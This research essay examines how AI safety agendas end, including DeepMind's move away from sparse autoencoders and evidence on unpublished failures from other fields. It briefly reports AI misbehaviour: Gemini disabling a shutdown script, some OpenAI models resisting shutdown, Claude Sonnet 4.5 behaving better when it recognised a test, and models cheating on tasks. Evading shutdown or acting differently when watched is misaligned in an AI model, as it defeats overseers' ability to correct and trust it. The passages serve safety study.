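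The total also includes work critical of autoencoders, such as *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* and a paper reporting that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Nanda co-authored 12 of the 44, according to Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding*, a version of the list that names all the authors. At least some of these were projects by junior researchers whom his team supervised, and such projects continue on their own schedule when the team's priorities change.

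Other papers defend the method. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued that autoencoders are good for steering if researchers select the right features. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues reported that autoencoders can improve unlearning, or making a model forget something. Steering and unlearning were among the applications where DeepMind had pointed to failures.

The most convincing successes are unexpected discoveries. Researchers supervised by the DeepMind team were using autoencoders to study why models invent facts when they found features that seemed to track whether a model knows anything about a person or thing. Changing the strength of these features made the model either invent answers instead of admitting ignorance or claim not to know the answers to easy questions. Nobody had trained the autoencoder to look for this, and a linear probe could have found it only if someone had already thought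 of the idea and labelled examples of it.

### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025 the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader change. The team had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and would instead work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI safe, using whatever methods worked.

The team gave several reasons. Its own and other people's progress towards full understanding had been disappointing. Autoencoders' reconstructions still had large errors, and many existing techniques worked poorly on models that reason at length and use tools. Models had also become more interesting to study directly, because they now cheated on tasks, detected when they were being tested, and sometimes resisted shutdown.

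The team thought it had made "significant tactical errors" in its research on autoencoders. For much of 2024 it had tried to reduce the reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, but it never knew how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. It said it had learned far more from practical tests like the one on harmful intent, and would have made faster progress if it had started with them. This lesson is more specific than those in most post-mortems, and it applies to any research where people can improve a metric without knowing whether the improvement is useful.

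To avoid repeating the mistake, the team now ties each project to a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a larger goal. The team tries simple methods first and aims to drop an approach if it shows no sign of success after two weeks.

Its main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, apparently because it often recognised that it was being tested. Researchers found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better. DeepMind's team acknowledged that subtracting the direction might have made the model misbehave for some other reason, but doubted this.

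In another example, the team explained a model's behaviour without using its internals. Gemini sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down partway through a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that Gemini was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority, it always complied. Researchers at Palisade later found that some OpenAI models occasionally still resisted, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

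In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the next day, Nanda said that case studies had strongly influenced his thinking. These case studies are persuasive examples of simple methods working, but the team chose them to support its argument. They can't show how often simple methods fail, or what several more years of ambitious research might have produced.

The team asked whether it was giving up. It answered "Maybe?" and conceded that, strictly speaking, it was abandoning the goal of complete reverse-engineering. It denied changing direction to prove its value to Google. It accepted that some people should continue curiosity-driven research, and said its members disagreed about how much there should be.

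### The replies, and sparse autoencoders in 2026

Richard Ngo, who writes about alignment, was sceptical of choosing research by its expected impact within about ten years. He wrote that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have been worse scientists if they had considered only plans that would have an impact within a decade. He also thought that many safety researchers had stopped trying to solve the fundamental problem, though he later said he was mainly criticising other parts of the field.

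Rohin Shah, a co-author of the March update, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from the kind of incremental work Ngo was criticising. He thought such work could substantially reduce the risk from AI without a deep theory of intelligence. Ngo answered that agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) were the only parts of AI safety that seemed reliably good to him. MIRI had closed its agent foundations team the year before, and DeepMind was now moving away from the more ambitious kind of interpretability.

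Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defended the original goal four days after the announcement. Gao argued that reports of its death were "greatly exaggerated", and pointed to progress in finding simple circuits that accurately describe how a network works. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out a particular computation. Gao also argued that a full understanding would make it much easier to tell what is happening inside a model. Later that month, *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* took a middle position. It credits the pragmatic side with seeing that research needs grounding in real behaviour and data, but argues that both sides miss something important.

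DeepMind's team also continued to work on autoencoders. On 19 December, Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2, a new collection for its Gemma 3 models. It covers every layer of models with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and includes versions adapted to chat. In Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team repeated that fundamental research on these tools had a lower priority. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) described the release as a response to a surge of recent work that used autoencoders to study how models carry out complex tasks.

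The release is consistent with the March decision, in which the team said autoencoders were worth keeping as a tool. It also helps outsiders who disagree with DeepMind, because they can use the new collection to try to prove it wrong without the expense of training their own autoencoders for large models. Researchers who wanted to continue MIRI's 2017 programme had no comparable resource.

The argument over pragmatic interpretability continued into 2026. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh warned that a tool that describes a model's thoughts in words may invent the thoughts that people are trying to monitor. yogesh told researchers to choose: "Either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric." DeepMind's team would presumably reply that it spent much of 2024 trying to understand models and still ended up moving a metric.

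The team had said it might return to fundamental research if there was significant progress on the core problems. Korznikov and colleagues' results make those problems look worse, but they also give anyone who wants to revive the agenda a clearer target. A new design would have to recover rare features as well as common ones, clearly outperform a partly random version of itself, and outperform a linear probe at something useful.

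## Whether others learn more from an explained failure: evidence from other fields

It is hard to tell whether DeepMind's account of its sparse autoencoder results changed anyone's plans, but researchers in medicine, social science and drug development have better records. They have counted how many disappointing results stay unpublished and measured how companies respond when a rival's drug fails. Very little of this evidence directly compares explained failures with unexplained ones, so it helps to first work out how useful knowing the reason for a failure could be.

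### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a research approach has a 30% chance of being workable, meaning it would succeed with enough time and money. The team behind a workable approach has a 45% chance of stopping for lack of staff or money, and a 5% chance of stopping over a technical obstacle. For an unworkable approach, those chances are 20% and 70%. All other teams carry on. Here is what happens to 2,000 such approaches.

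| What happened | Workable | Unworkable | Share workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped for lack of staff or money | 270 | 280 | 49% |
| Stopped over a technical obstacle | 30 | 980 | 3% |
| Stopped for either reason | 300 | 1,260 | 19% |
| Still going | 300 | 140 | 68% |

If an observer knows only that a team has stopped, and not why, the chance that its approach is workable is 19% (300 of the 1,560 stopped approaches). If the team reports an obstacle, the chance drops to 3% (30 of 1,010). If it reports losing its staff or money, the chance is 49% (270 of 550). This is higher than the original 30% because most unworkable approaches in the example hit an obstacle before the money runs out.

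Suppose a newcomer will take up an abandoned approach only if it has at least a one in four chance of being workable. If no team explains why it stopped, she will pass over all 1,560 approaches, including the 300 that are workable. If every team gives its reason, she will consider the 550 that ran out of staff or money, of which 270 are workable.

Quiet abandonment can mislead an observer more than a bare announcement does. If she thinks a team is still working when it has stopped, she will put the chance at 68% instead of 19%.

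All of this assumes that the stated reasons are true, but a team may prefer to blame its budget rather than its idea. If half the teams that hit an obstacle say they ran out of staff or money, 1,055 teams will give that reason, and only 285 of their approaches will be workable. The chance that such an approach is workable falls from 49% to 27%. If all of them say it, the chance falls to 19%, the same as if the newcomer had heard no reason at all. For any obstacle that is reported, the chance is still 3%, because no team in the example invents one.

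Admitting that an idea failed is therefore more informative than blaming the budget, although teams can also misjudge why their own work failed. MIRI and Ought both said they could not tell whether the idea was flawed or the failure had another cause, such as poor execution or a badly chosen task. If some teams mistake their own poor execution for an obstacle, the 3% figure will be too low.

### Results that nobody writes up

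Unpublished studies are hard to count because there is usually no list of them. In *Publication bias in the social sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) avoided this problem by studying 221 experiments from Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences, a programme that runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. The programme keeps a record of the experiments it has run, so they could check which of the 221 were never published.

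EASE's *Publication bias in social sciences* (2014), a summary for science editors, reports that about half of a set of social science experiments had appeared in print. About 60% of those with strong results had been published, but only 20% of those with null results (no clear effect). Poor quality is unlikely to explain the gap, since every proposal had passed demanding peer review before the experiment was run.

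Much of the gap arose before researchers submitted anything to a journal. Null results were 40 percentage points less likely than strong ones to be published, and 60 points less likely to be written up at all. This makes it less likely that forums will solve the problem, because a researcher who can post a failed experiment on LessWrong without persuading an editor still has to want to write it up.

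With a Registered Report, a journal accepts a study based on its plan and promises to publish it whatever the results, so researchers are less tempted to leave out failures. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison in psychology by Scheel and colleagues, in which 96% of 152 standard papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Researchers choose the format and may prefer it for riskier ideas, so the promise to publish may not explain the whole difference. But the gap is so large that the standard papers probably leave out many failures.

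Clinical trials that stop early are a closer parallel to abandoned research agendas. In the main study, Kasenda and colleagues (2014) followed 1,017 trials approved by one of six ethics boards in Germany, Switzerland and Canada. In their published plan, *Learning from failure*, they expected 10% to 20% of the trials to stop early. According to *Tracking the timely dissemination of clinical studies*, 25% did, and the stopped trials were much more likely to remain unpublished.

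Later studies of particular diseases found larger gaps. The table below adds figures from *Profiles of research waste in randomized clinical trials*, which covers breast cancer, and *Analysis of the discontinuation and nonpublication of neurooncological randomized clinical trials*, which covers tumours of the brain and nervous system.

| Trials | Number | Unpublished if stopped early | Unpublished if completed |
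|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by the six ethics boards | 1,017 | 55% | 34% |
| Breast cancer | 240 | 71% | 11% |
| Brain and nervous system tumours | 139 | 88% | 21% |

The studies chose their trials in different ways, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern is the same in each. Public registers don't supply the missing results either. *Discontinuation and nonpublication analysis of chronic pain randomized controlled trials* looked for data from 112 stopped trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American register, and found none for 90 of them. Of the other 22 trials, 15 were inconclusive, five were heading towards a negative result and two towards a positive one.

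Most trials that stop early do so for practical reasons. In *Terminated Trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database*, Williams, Tse and colleagues (2015) studied 905 trials that had ended early and had results on the register. They found that 68% had stopped for reasons unrelated to the data collected, such as slow enrolment of patients. Among the 45 breast cancer trials that stopped early, 18 had trouble recruiting patients, eight lacked resources, and only seven stopped because the treatment looked unlikely to work.

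In the invented example, lack of staff or money explains only 35% of the endings. If practical reasons are as common in AI safety as they are in medicine, an unexplained ending is weaker evidence against an idea than the example suggests, so a stated reason is more useful. But the comparison is loose, because a trial can't continue without patients. Theorists can work on a hard problem for years with very little money, so they have more opportunity to hit a real obstacle.

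### Drug companies after a rival's failure

None of this shows that anyone would have used the missing results, but the pandemic provides some direct evidence. *The scientific chaos phase of the great pandemic* followed registered COVID-19 trials for two years and found that 17.4% of those testing a treatment or other intervention stopped early. Of these, 39.8% gave no reason and 29.1% had trouble enrolling patients. Another 12.6% stopped because of new evidence or treatment guidelines, so at least one in eight ended because of other people's findings.

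The best study of how rivals respond is Krieger's *Trials and Terminations* (2021). It tracks 10,639 drug projects between 1997 and 2014, counting each pairing of a drug and a disease as one project. All had reached phase II, usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. Only about 16% of drugs that start phase II eventually win approval in the United States, so rivals had many failures to learn from.

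When a rival's drug fails, a company has a reason to continue developing its own, because it will face less competition if it succeeds. But if both drugs act on the same molecule in the same way, the failure also suggests that the company's drug may not work either. Krieger separated these effects by sorting rivals according to whether their drugs were aimed at the same disease, the same biological target, or both. He then compared companies that had heard of a rival's failure in the previous six months with others whose projects were of a similar age and aimed at the same disease.

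| The rival's failed drug | Change in how often companies dropped their own project |
|---|---|
| Same disease and same target | Up 109% |
| Different disease but same target | Up 17% |
| Same disease but different target | No significant change |

Companies dropped an average of about 1.2% of projects per quarter, so doubling that rate still left most projects running. The effect of the most closely related failures appeared almost entirely within six months of the news. Google DeepMind's update on sparse autoencoders was news of a closely related failure for groups using the same tool for the same purpose.

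Companies can respond directly to a competitor's failure. In spring 2018, Incyte announced that its cancer drug, which blocks an enzyme called IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug and cited a competitor's failure as part of the reason. Bristol-Myers Squibb ended three trials of another IDO drug, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition, citing the "emerging data on the IDO pathway".

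Similar drugs might also fail at about the same time because they share a flaw that each company discovers from its own data. To test this, Krieger looked only at projects that were probably too young to have finished their first phase II trial, and the results were much the same. He also found no rise in abandoned projects in the months before the rival's announcement, as there might have been if the companies had been discovering the flaw independently.

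Companies with more evidence of their own responded less to other companies' failures. When a drug failed in phase II, companies with similar drugs already in the larger phase III trials showed no response. If the same is true in AI safety, published failures will mostly influence people who are choosing a topic or have just started, while experienced researchers will rely on their own results.

#### The reason for the failure

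Krieger measured how companies respond to learning that a rival has stopped, not to learning why. Announcements vary widely in detail, but his main analysis does not compare detailed ones with vague ones. The nearest comparison is between failures with and without a press release, and he found no significant difference. This is weak evidence against the value of reasons, because a press release may publicize a failure without explaining it.

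Companies should learn more from a rival's failure when they know its cause. Krieger cites an AstraZeneca study of 142 of the company's own projects. About half of the safety failures in its clinical trials came from the drug's effect on its intended target, and the other half from unintended effects elsewhere in the body. A rival with a drug for the same target should worry a lot about the first kind of failure and much less about the second. If the announcement mentions only "safety concerns", the rival can't tell which kind it was. Krieger notes that a scientific paper may eventually settle the question, but it can take years to appear, and companies often don't have to publish one.

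However, a drug company learns more from a bare announcement of failure than an AI safety researcher usually would. Patents, papers and trial registers normally show which molecule a drug acts on and which disease it is for, long before the drug fails. After MIRI's 2020 announcement, by contrast, outsiders knew roughly what problem MIRI had been trying to solve, but not what its approach had been.

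Even with these disclosure rules, quiet abandonment is common. Krieger calls a project a zombie if the company neither officially drops it nor takes it further. Of the projects he could follow for long enough, companies had formally ended 37%. The figure rose to 51% when he included projects with no further reported development. By this count, more than a quarter of the projects that had ended did so without an announcement.

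#### Learning and overreacting

Krieger estimated that companies would have ended about 5% fewer projects during the period if they had been unable to learn from rivals using the same technology, and that this learning led them to reallocate more than $2 billion. The estimate is rough, because companies would also have started different projects if nobody had disclosed anything.

He could not say whether the extra cancellations were wise. Some companies may have saved years of work on a hopeless drug, and others may have dropped one that would have succeeded. He also warned that companies can rush into and out of the same areas together, which may suit each company but leaves society with less variety in its experiments.

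Alignment researchers could overreact in a similar way, since a few well-known groups influence what many newcomers work on. A detailed explanation should make this less likely, because readers can see which projects the failure does not affect.

### How retractions affect other researchers

A retraction is a much stronger signal than a cancelled trial because it withdraws something that people already believed. Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2015) examined how more than 1,100 scientific retractions affected neighbouring research. They took articles on closely related subjects published before each retraction and compared their citations with those of similar articles elsewhere. After the retraction, the related articles lost 5% to 10% of their citations, and the loss was lasting. The affected fields also had fewer new articles and less funding.

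These articles were not at fault, so the losses could be unfair. Scientists might avoid a field because they fear for their own reputations, or because they have learned that its foundations are weak, in which case leaving is sensible. Azoulay and colleagues thought the evidence fitted the first explanation but could not rule out the second.

The losses were larger when the retracted article involved fraud or misconduct than when it contained an honest mistake. This is the closest these studies come to showing that the reason for a failure changes what other people do. It also supports the reputation explanation, since a false finding is equally useless to build on whether its author invented it or made a mistake. Others may even learn more about how hard the subject is from an honest mistake.

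Science 2.0's *Should scientists handle retractions differently?* reprints a press release in which Azoulay called for journals to help readers "spell out the reasons for the retractions". His argument applies beyond journals. If readers know that an author mixed up two columns of data, the error gives them no reason to distrust other laboratories.

Researchers who retract a paper also lose citations to their other work. In *The Career Effects of Scandal*, Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2015) found that these citations fell by an average of 10% after a retraction, compared with those of similar scientists who had none. They interpreted this as other scientists concluding that the researcher's work had been mediocre all along.

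Retractions harm less prominent authors more. Clancy's *Does Science Self-Correct?* reviews a 2019 study by Jin, Jones, Lu and Uzzi of retracted papers with several authors. Authors in the top 10% by reputation lost hardly any citations to their other work, while everyone else lost significantly more. A junior researcher therefore has a real reason to hesitate before publishing a failure, even if a famous co-author sees no risk.

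But retractions are a harsh comparison for most AI safety cases. Many retractions follow misconduct or an error that someone else found, whereas Redwood Research corrected itself, and a post-mortem may not withdraw any finding. The figures from these studies are therefore more useful as a warning about careless announcements than as an estimate of the harm from a careful one.

### Machine learning's venues for failures

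Machine learning is the closest of these fields to alignment research and shares some of its people and conferences. Its researchers also have trouble reporting failures. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* describes a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles about using machine learning to solve equations for fluids. Of these, 93% claimed to beat the standard numerical methods, but 79% of those claims depended on a weak comparison. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that researchers almost never publish when machine learning does worse.

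#### Workshops on negative results

Researchers have set up several venues to encourage papers on negative results. One of them, the *Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP* (natural language processing), published a little over 110 papers in its six editions between 2020 and 2025. The yearly number peaked at about 25 in 2022 and was 16 in 2025. The workshop received only 25 submissions that year (Workshop on Insights from Negative Results, 2025, preface), so it accepted 64% of them. The main shortage seems to be of people who want to write such papers.

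For 2026, the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP planned to ask authors with accepted papers to name the work that had reported the original positive result. It could then hold discussions between the two groups of authors. This addresses a common problem with negative results, that readers don't know whether the method failed or the people testing it made a mistake.

A workshop series called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" covers deep learning more generally. The 14 papers in *Proceedings on "I Can't Believe It's Not Better"* (PMLR, 2025) include one that tested the AI systems developers use to judge whether other models' answers are safe. Under the series' *reviewer guidelines*, reviewers assess how well each paper investigates its negative outcome. The series gives one award for the most surprising result and another for the best-explained paper. The organisers devoted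 the 2026 workshop to large language models, including work on aligning them, and hoped to stop teams from "retracing unproductive paths".

These workshops show that people will write useful papers about failures if asked, but not how many researchers then avoided a dead end. Most of the papers also concern a single method or test, which a few people can investigate in months. A team that had spent five years on an agenda would struggle to explain it in the four pages the language-processing workshop allows for a short paper.

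#### Retrospectives

ML Retrospectives asked people to reconsider their published work. Authors could admit, for example, that they had barely tuned the method they compared theirs with, or had left out a dataset on which their method did badly. The project encouraged them to write as if they were talking to a friend who wanted to build on the research.

The first Retrospectives workshop, held at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2019, encouraged researchers to reassess their own earlier papers. *Ideas for Improving the Field of Machine Learning* (Sodhani, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2020) reports what participants thought was stopping people from writing these retrospectives. Researchers earn jobs and promotion through papers at leading conferences, and a retrospective takes time but doesn't count as such a paper. Participants also worried that admitting mistakes in print could hurt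 junior researchers' careers, and suggested that senior people go first. The 2019 study of retracted papers suggests this is good advice, since established authors had less to lose.

Participants considered making retrospectives compulsory but thought authors might resent the requirement and do the bare minimum. They also suggested letting people cite individual versions of a paper, so that authors would get some credit for adding their later views to the original. Redwood could have used this approach for the doubts it expressed only in a forum post.

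A second workshop followed at another conference in 2020. The third, held that December and renamed ML-RSA, shifted its main focus to surveys and analyses of whole subfields, though it still accepted retrospectives. The project's home page still advertised a 2020 workshop long after it was over. The project, which had asked researchers to be open about their old work, seems to have faded away without an announcement.

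#### A track for refutations

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, proposed a more prestigious venue, a "Refutations and Critiques" track at the largest machine learning conferences for papers that correct earlier work, including a researcher's own. Unlike journals, these conferences have no editors who can withdraw a flawed paper after accepting it, and usually no way to attach a correction.

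Schaeffer and colleagues give examples of errors that survived even after somebody had pointed them out. OpenAI's 2020 paper on learning to summarise from human feedback gave a formula for how far a model's answers drift from its original behaviour when the best of several attempts is picked. The paper presented the formula as exact, but it gives only an upper limit. Later researchers used it to study what happens when a model is optimised too heavily to score well with an imperfect judge, and Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no one who had checked whether those results change. In another case, a published critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples had only 2% as many citations as the paper.

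Schaeffer and colleagues answer several objections to a special track for critical papers. Leading conferences already accept some of these papers, but reviewers are often indifferent to them and occasionally have ties to the work being criticized. The track could attract petty or hostile submissions, so reviewers would have to reject complaints about minor details and let the original authors respond. Refutations can also be wrong. In one example, critics of a method for resisting adversarial attacks later found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims.

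The track would suit some endings better than others. Reviewers would judge a submission partly by how influential the criticised work is and how much the submission changes people's beliefs. Somebody could submit a refutation of an influential claim about sparse autoencoders, for example. But Ought made only modest claims about its experiments with film reviews, so there would be little to refute in an account of why the group moved on.

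The paper appeared in NeurIPS's position paper track in 2025. The closest thing to action since then is a reproducibility track. In NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the organisers of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge announced that it would become an official part of the conference, due to open in Sydney on 6 December 2026. The challenge began in 2018 and invites people to repeat published experiments. Its organisers say that a careful failure to reproduce a result is as valuable as a success.

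In its May newsletter, NeurIPS (2026) called the track an experiment. The track is also narrower than the proposal, which was partly about experiments that can be repeated but are misinterpreted in the original paper. The announcement doesn't mention Schaeffer and colleagues, and the challenge had been moving closer to the main conference for years, so their proposal may not have influenced the track.

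#### AI agents as replicators

Replication has meanwhile become much cheaper. *Reproducing ICML 2026*, by ICML 2026 Agent Repro, invited people to use coding agents to reproduce papers from that year's ICML, another leading conference, and publish a log of every experiment, including the failures. Early participants were each offered $20 of computing credit. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 people took part and examined 2,226 papers in 19 days.

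An automated judge found that 51% of the papers had at least one claim that held up, and 23% had at least one that was false or contested. For 242 papers, independent attempts disagreed. Many tests were smaller than the originals or lacked necessary materials, so a failed attempt doesn't prove that a paper is wrong. But if a team has published its methods, dozens of cheap attempts by other people would be a good way to find out whether an abandoned agenda failed because of the idea or the execution.

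*Dead Science Walking* (2026) warns that missing negative results are also a problem for AI research systems, because the published literature is their training data. A system trained mainly on successes may propose ideas that people have already tried without success. The same paper notes that systems that summarise research can leave out negative findings, so even a published failure may not reach someone who relies on a summary.

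### From single trials to whole agendas

People rarely write up disappointing work unless someone expects them to, and this is the finding that carries over best to AI safety. The causes, such as lack of time, weak incentives and interest in the next project, are at least as strong there as in medicine. AI safety also has no register that lists every project when it starts, so missing results are harder to notice.

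The size of the response carries over much less well. Krieger could identify exactly which projects shared a target with a failed drug, but it is often unclear whether two alignment agendas depend on the same assumption. A drug trial also answers a fairly narrow question, whereas an agenda that has produced 20 papers may contain both sound and useless ideas, and readers can't learn which are which from a single announcement. And a phase II trial costs tens of millions of dollars by some estimates, so companies have a strong incentive to follow their rivals' failures closely. A student choosing a thesis topic has less at stake and no paid analyst to follow the announcements for her.

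No one in these fields has randomly chosen which abandoned agendas get an explanation and then tracked what other researchers did. There are too few agendas for this to work well, but a funder that supports hundreds of small projects could run a similar experiment. It could pay a random half of the teams that stop early to write a post-mortem, publish a one-line notice for the rest, and check a few years later how many people had repeated or revived each project. It could also ask new applicants which of these accounts they had read before choosing their topic.

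## What the cases have in common and where they differ

A funder who wanted to run such an experiment would keep its own list of projects that stopped early. AI safety as a whole has no official list of this kind. The closest is the annual *Shallow review* of technical AI safety, which Arb Research first produced in 2023.

### What the annual surveys record

The people who compiled the 2023 edition complained that the field had almost no common knowledge of who was doing what, which work researchers had abandoned and why, or which they had only renamed. One of them wrote that the active agendas had changed completely in the five years since he entered the field.

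The shallow reviews of technical AI safety used a generous inclusion rule. The reviewers had to have heard of an agenda, and at least one person had to have worked on it recently. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* started with the previous year's list, moved agendas with no public output to a separate list, and put those the reviewers knew to be inactive in a "Graveyard". The reviewers spent about an hour on each entry that year and about two hours in 2025.

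The compilers therefore list an agenda in the Graveyard only if they learn that it has ended. Here are eight entries from the 2024 and 2025 Graveyards, each with the reason an outsider could find for why the agenda ended.

| Entry | Edition | Reason given in public |
|---|---|---|
| The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford | 2024 | Growing administrative obstacles at its university |
| MIRI's agent foundations team | 2024 | Unlikely to produce significant results in time |
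| OpenAI's AGI Readiness team | 2024 | Its head left, partly to publish more freely |
| The name of OpenAI's Superalignment team | 2024 | A dispute over priorities and a reorganisation |
| David Krueger's lab at Cambridge | 2024 | None needed, since the same edition lists his lab at Mila in Montreal |
| Work on how language models interact, by the Alignment of Complex Systems Group | 2024 | None in the survey |
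| Half of FAIR, a research lab at Meta | 2025 | None in the survey |
| Science of Evals | 2025 | None in the survey |

The first five entries are institutions or teams, which are hard to close secretly because people lose their jobs or move, and somebody asks why. The entries on language model interactions and the science of evals are lines of research, which can stop without anyone outside noticing. Eight entries are too few to prove much, but they fit what happened at MIRI, which announced a team's closure separately but reported dropping its machine learning agenda in a few sentences of a late annual review.

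Agendas also drop out of the main list. By a rough count, ten of the about 55 entries in the 2023 edition have no matching heading in the main list for 2024. Three of the ten were projects of one or two people with grants of $33,200 to $86,000. Researchers did give an explanation for at least one of the ten. A small group had been studying the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI system's abilities might suddenly outgrow its alignment, and the group's listed output for 2023 was a post-mortem.

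### Why the count is unreliable

The missing headings don't show that ten agendas ended. In 2023, for example, the list had an entry for "social-instinct AGI", one researcher's work on how the brain produces social and moral instincts. The 2024 edition initially omitted it, but the compilers restored it after the researcher pointed this out in the comments and said he had just posted an update on his work. In 2025 the same agenda appeared as "Brainlike-AGI Safety", with six outputs. Someone comparing only the headings might have twice concluded that the agenda had ended, first when it was omitted and again when it was renamed.

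An idea can also come back at a different organisation. In 2023 Anthropic had an agenda called externalised reasoning oversight, which meant training models to write out their real reasoning in plain English so that people could check it for danger. The survey's 2024 edition lists no public output from it that year. By 2025 the survey had a category for monitoring models' chains of thought, and researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published on the subject.

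Sometimes a new name for an agenda shows that researchers have lowered their hopes for it. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* has the heading "Good-enough mech interp" where the 2023 edition had an entry for "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability. The compilers explained that most such agendas were no longer trying to reconstruct everything a model computes, a year before DeepMind's team announced that it had given up that goal.

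A similar count for 2025 would mean very little, because the compilers rearranged the whole list. They described the new agendas as "less charisma-based and more about solution type". FAR AI and Apollo Research, for example, had their own headings in 2024, but in 2025 their people appear under the kinds of work they do.

The compilers also had trouble finding out what had happened to well-known projects. In their 2023 entry for Ought, they wrote that some sort of pivot or spin-off had happened and that the details were unclear, although Ought had announced the spin-off that September. They described recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems, as "supposedly not dead" and as one of the tools the Superalignment team would build. A year later, when the team no longer existed, they kept the sentence but named OpenAI as the builder.

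The record also contains plain mistakes. A commenter from AE Studio, a company that works on neglected approaches to alignment, pointed out that the three outputs listed for it in 2025 had correct links but nonexistent titles. A listed critique of its work linked to nothing real. The commenter suspected that a language model had made them up. The compilers had used language models to process links and said they had watched the results closely. Such errors are a serious problem in a record of dead ends, because a reader who cannot find a paper may conclude that its authors withdrew it.

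The compilers are open about these limits, and they had little money for the work. Open Philanthropy contributed $5,000 towards updating the 2023 edition, according to its page *Arb Research Shallow Review of AI Safety Research*. Other donors also contributed. The outputs listed for 2025 include a call for proposals in which Open Philanthropy offered $40 million for technical AI safety research in 21 areas. A small fraction of that sum would pay someone to ask every team that stopped what had happened.

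Funders are well placed to ask how a project ended, because they know which projects they paid for and when the money ran out. But grant announcements describe the start of a project. The two-sentence notice for the survey gives the grant's amount and purpose and doesn't mention any report on the results.

A funder's records could add details missing from the public record, as the case of Coordinal Research shows. In December 2025, Arb Research listed this start-up as active but without public output. Early in 2026, its founder made a last attempt to finish an app and to get AI agents to do well on a benchmark of research tasks. The agents' average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month, for about $30,000 of computing, but a friend who tried the app couldn't work out how to use it. The founder was burned out and decided to stop unless someone funded the work. Coefficient Giving (formerly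 Open Philanthropy) declined his proposed budget of $1 million. If he hadn't published a long account of all this, outsiders would have seen only an organisation with no output.

### The cases side by side

The six cases are much better documented than most of the agendas in the surveys. The table below applies the four questions from the beginning. MIRI has three rows because it ended three programmes, and amplification has two because OpenAI and Ought stopped in different ways.

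| What ended | Announced? | Reasons an outsider could check or use? | Data or methods released? | Visible later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's machine learning agenda | In passing, over a year late | No | The list of problems | None that depended on the announcement |
| MIRI's 2017 programme | Yes | No, only three possible causes | No | None |
| MIRI's agent foundations team | Yes | Partly | Much of the research | Former members continued it |
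| Amplification at OpenAI | No | No | The method and toy results | Later methods resemble parts of it |
| Factored cognition at Ought | Only the winding down | Partly | Yes | Elicit used part of it |
| Debates between people at OpenAI | Partly | Yes | Mostly | New rules to deal with the obstacle |
| Redwood's injury classifier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some citations and an informal test |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | Yes | Only about resources | Code for its main experiment | Work at Anthropic and elsewhere |
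| Fundamental research on sparse autoencoders at DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Later critics cite it |

#### Experiments and theory

The three cases in the table with a clear "yes" for reasons all involve experiments. MIRI's reasons were instead judgements about how tractable a problem was, how much hope MIRI's leaders had, and how much time was left. This suggests that teams get clearer reasons for stopping from experiments than from theory.

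But the best explanation in the table, the obfuscated arguments problem, is largely theoretical. OpenAI's researchers noticed it while watching people debate, then wrote out steps for constructing such arguments that anyone can follow on paper. Experiments don't always produce a clear reason for ending an agenda. Ought and the Superalignment team both ran careful experiments, but neither judged whether its method worked when the work ended.

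A better explanation may be that some teams had decided what would count as failure. The debate researchers had a target for judges' accuracy, DeepMind's team had a prediction to test, and Redwood wanted a filter that never let an injury through. All three could show how their results differed from what they expected. MIRI's work on agent foundations had no comparable test.

Theorists can set such tests too, because a proof either establishes the promised result or doesn't. That let other researchers find and repair the error in the 2025 debate theorem. A team working on foundations could name the theorem it hopes to prove within three years and say what it would conclude if it failed.

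#### Endings without a known cause

MIRI (for its 2017 programme), Ought, Redwood and DeepMind's team all offered possible causes but could not confirm one. An announcement that leaves the cause open is therefore normal, even from people trying to be candid.

Leaving several explanations open matters less if the team has released enough for outsiders to test them. Korznikov and colleagues could investigate one of DeepMind's possible explanations without the team's help. MIRI's three explanations are no closer to being settled than they were in 2020, because outsiders have nothing to test.

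#### Agendas that outlive their organisations

Arb Research put MIRI's agent foundations team in the 2024 Graveyard, but its 2025 edition lists ten outputs on agent foundations and four more on "tiling agents", its heading for the problem of self-modifying AI that Demski had gone back to. The same edition lists six outputs on debate and four on weak-to-strong generalisation. Arb also reports that OpenAI has no named successor to Superalignment. The Superalignment team's ideas therefore survived more visibly outside OpenAI than inside it.

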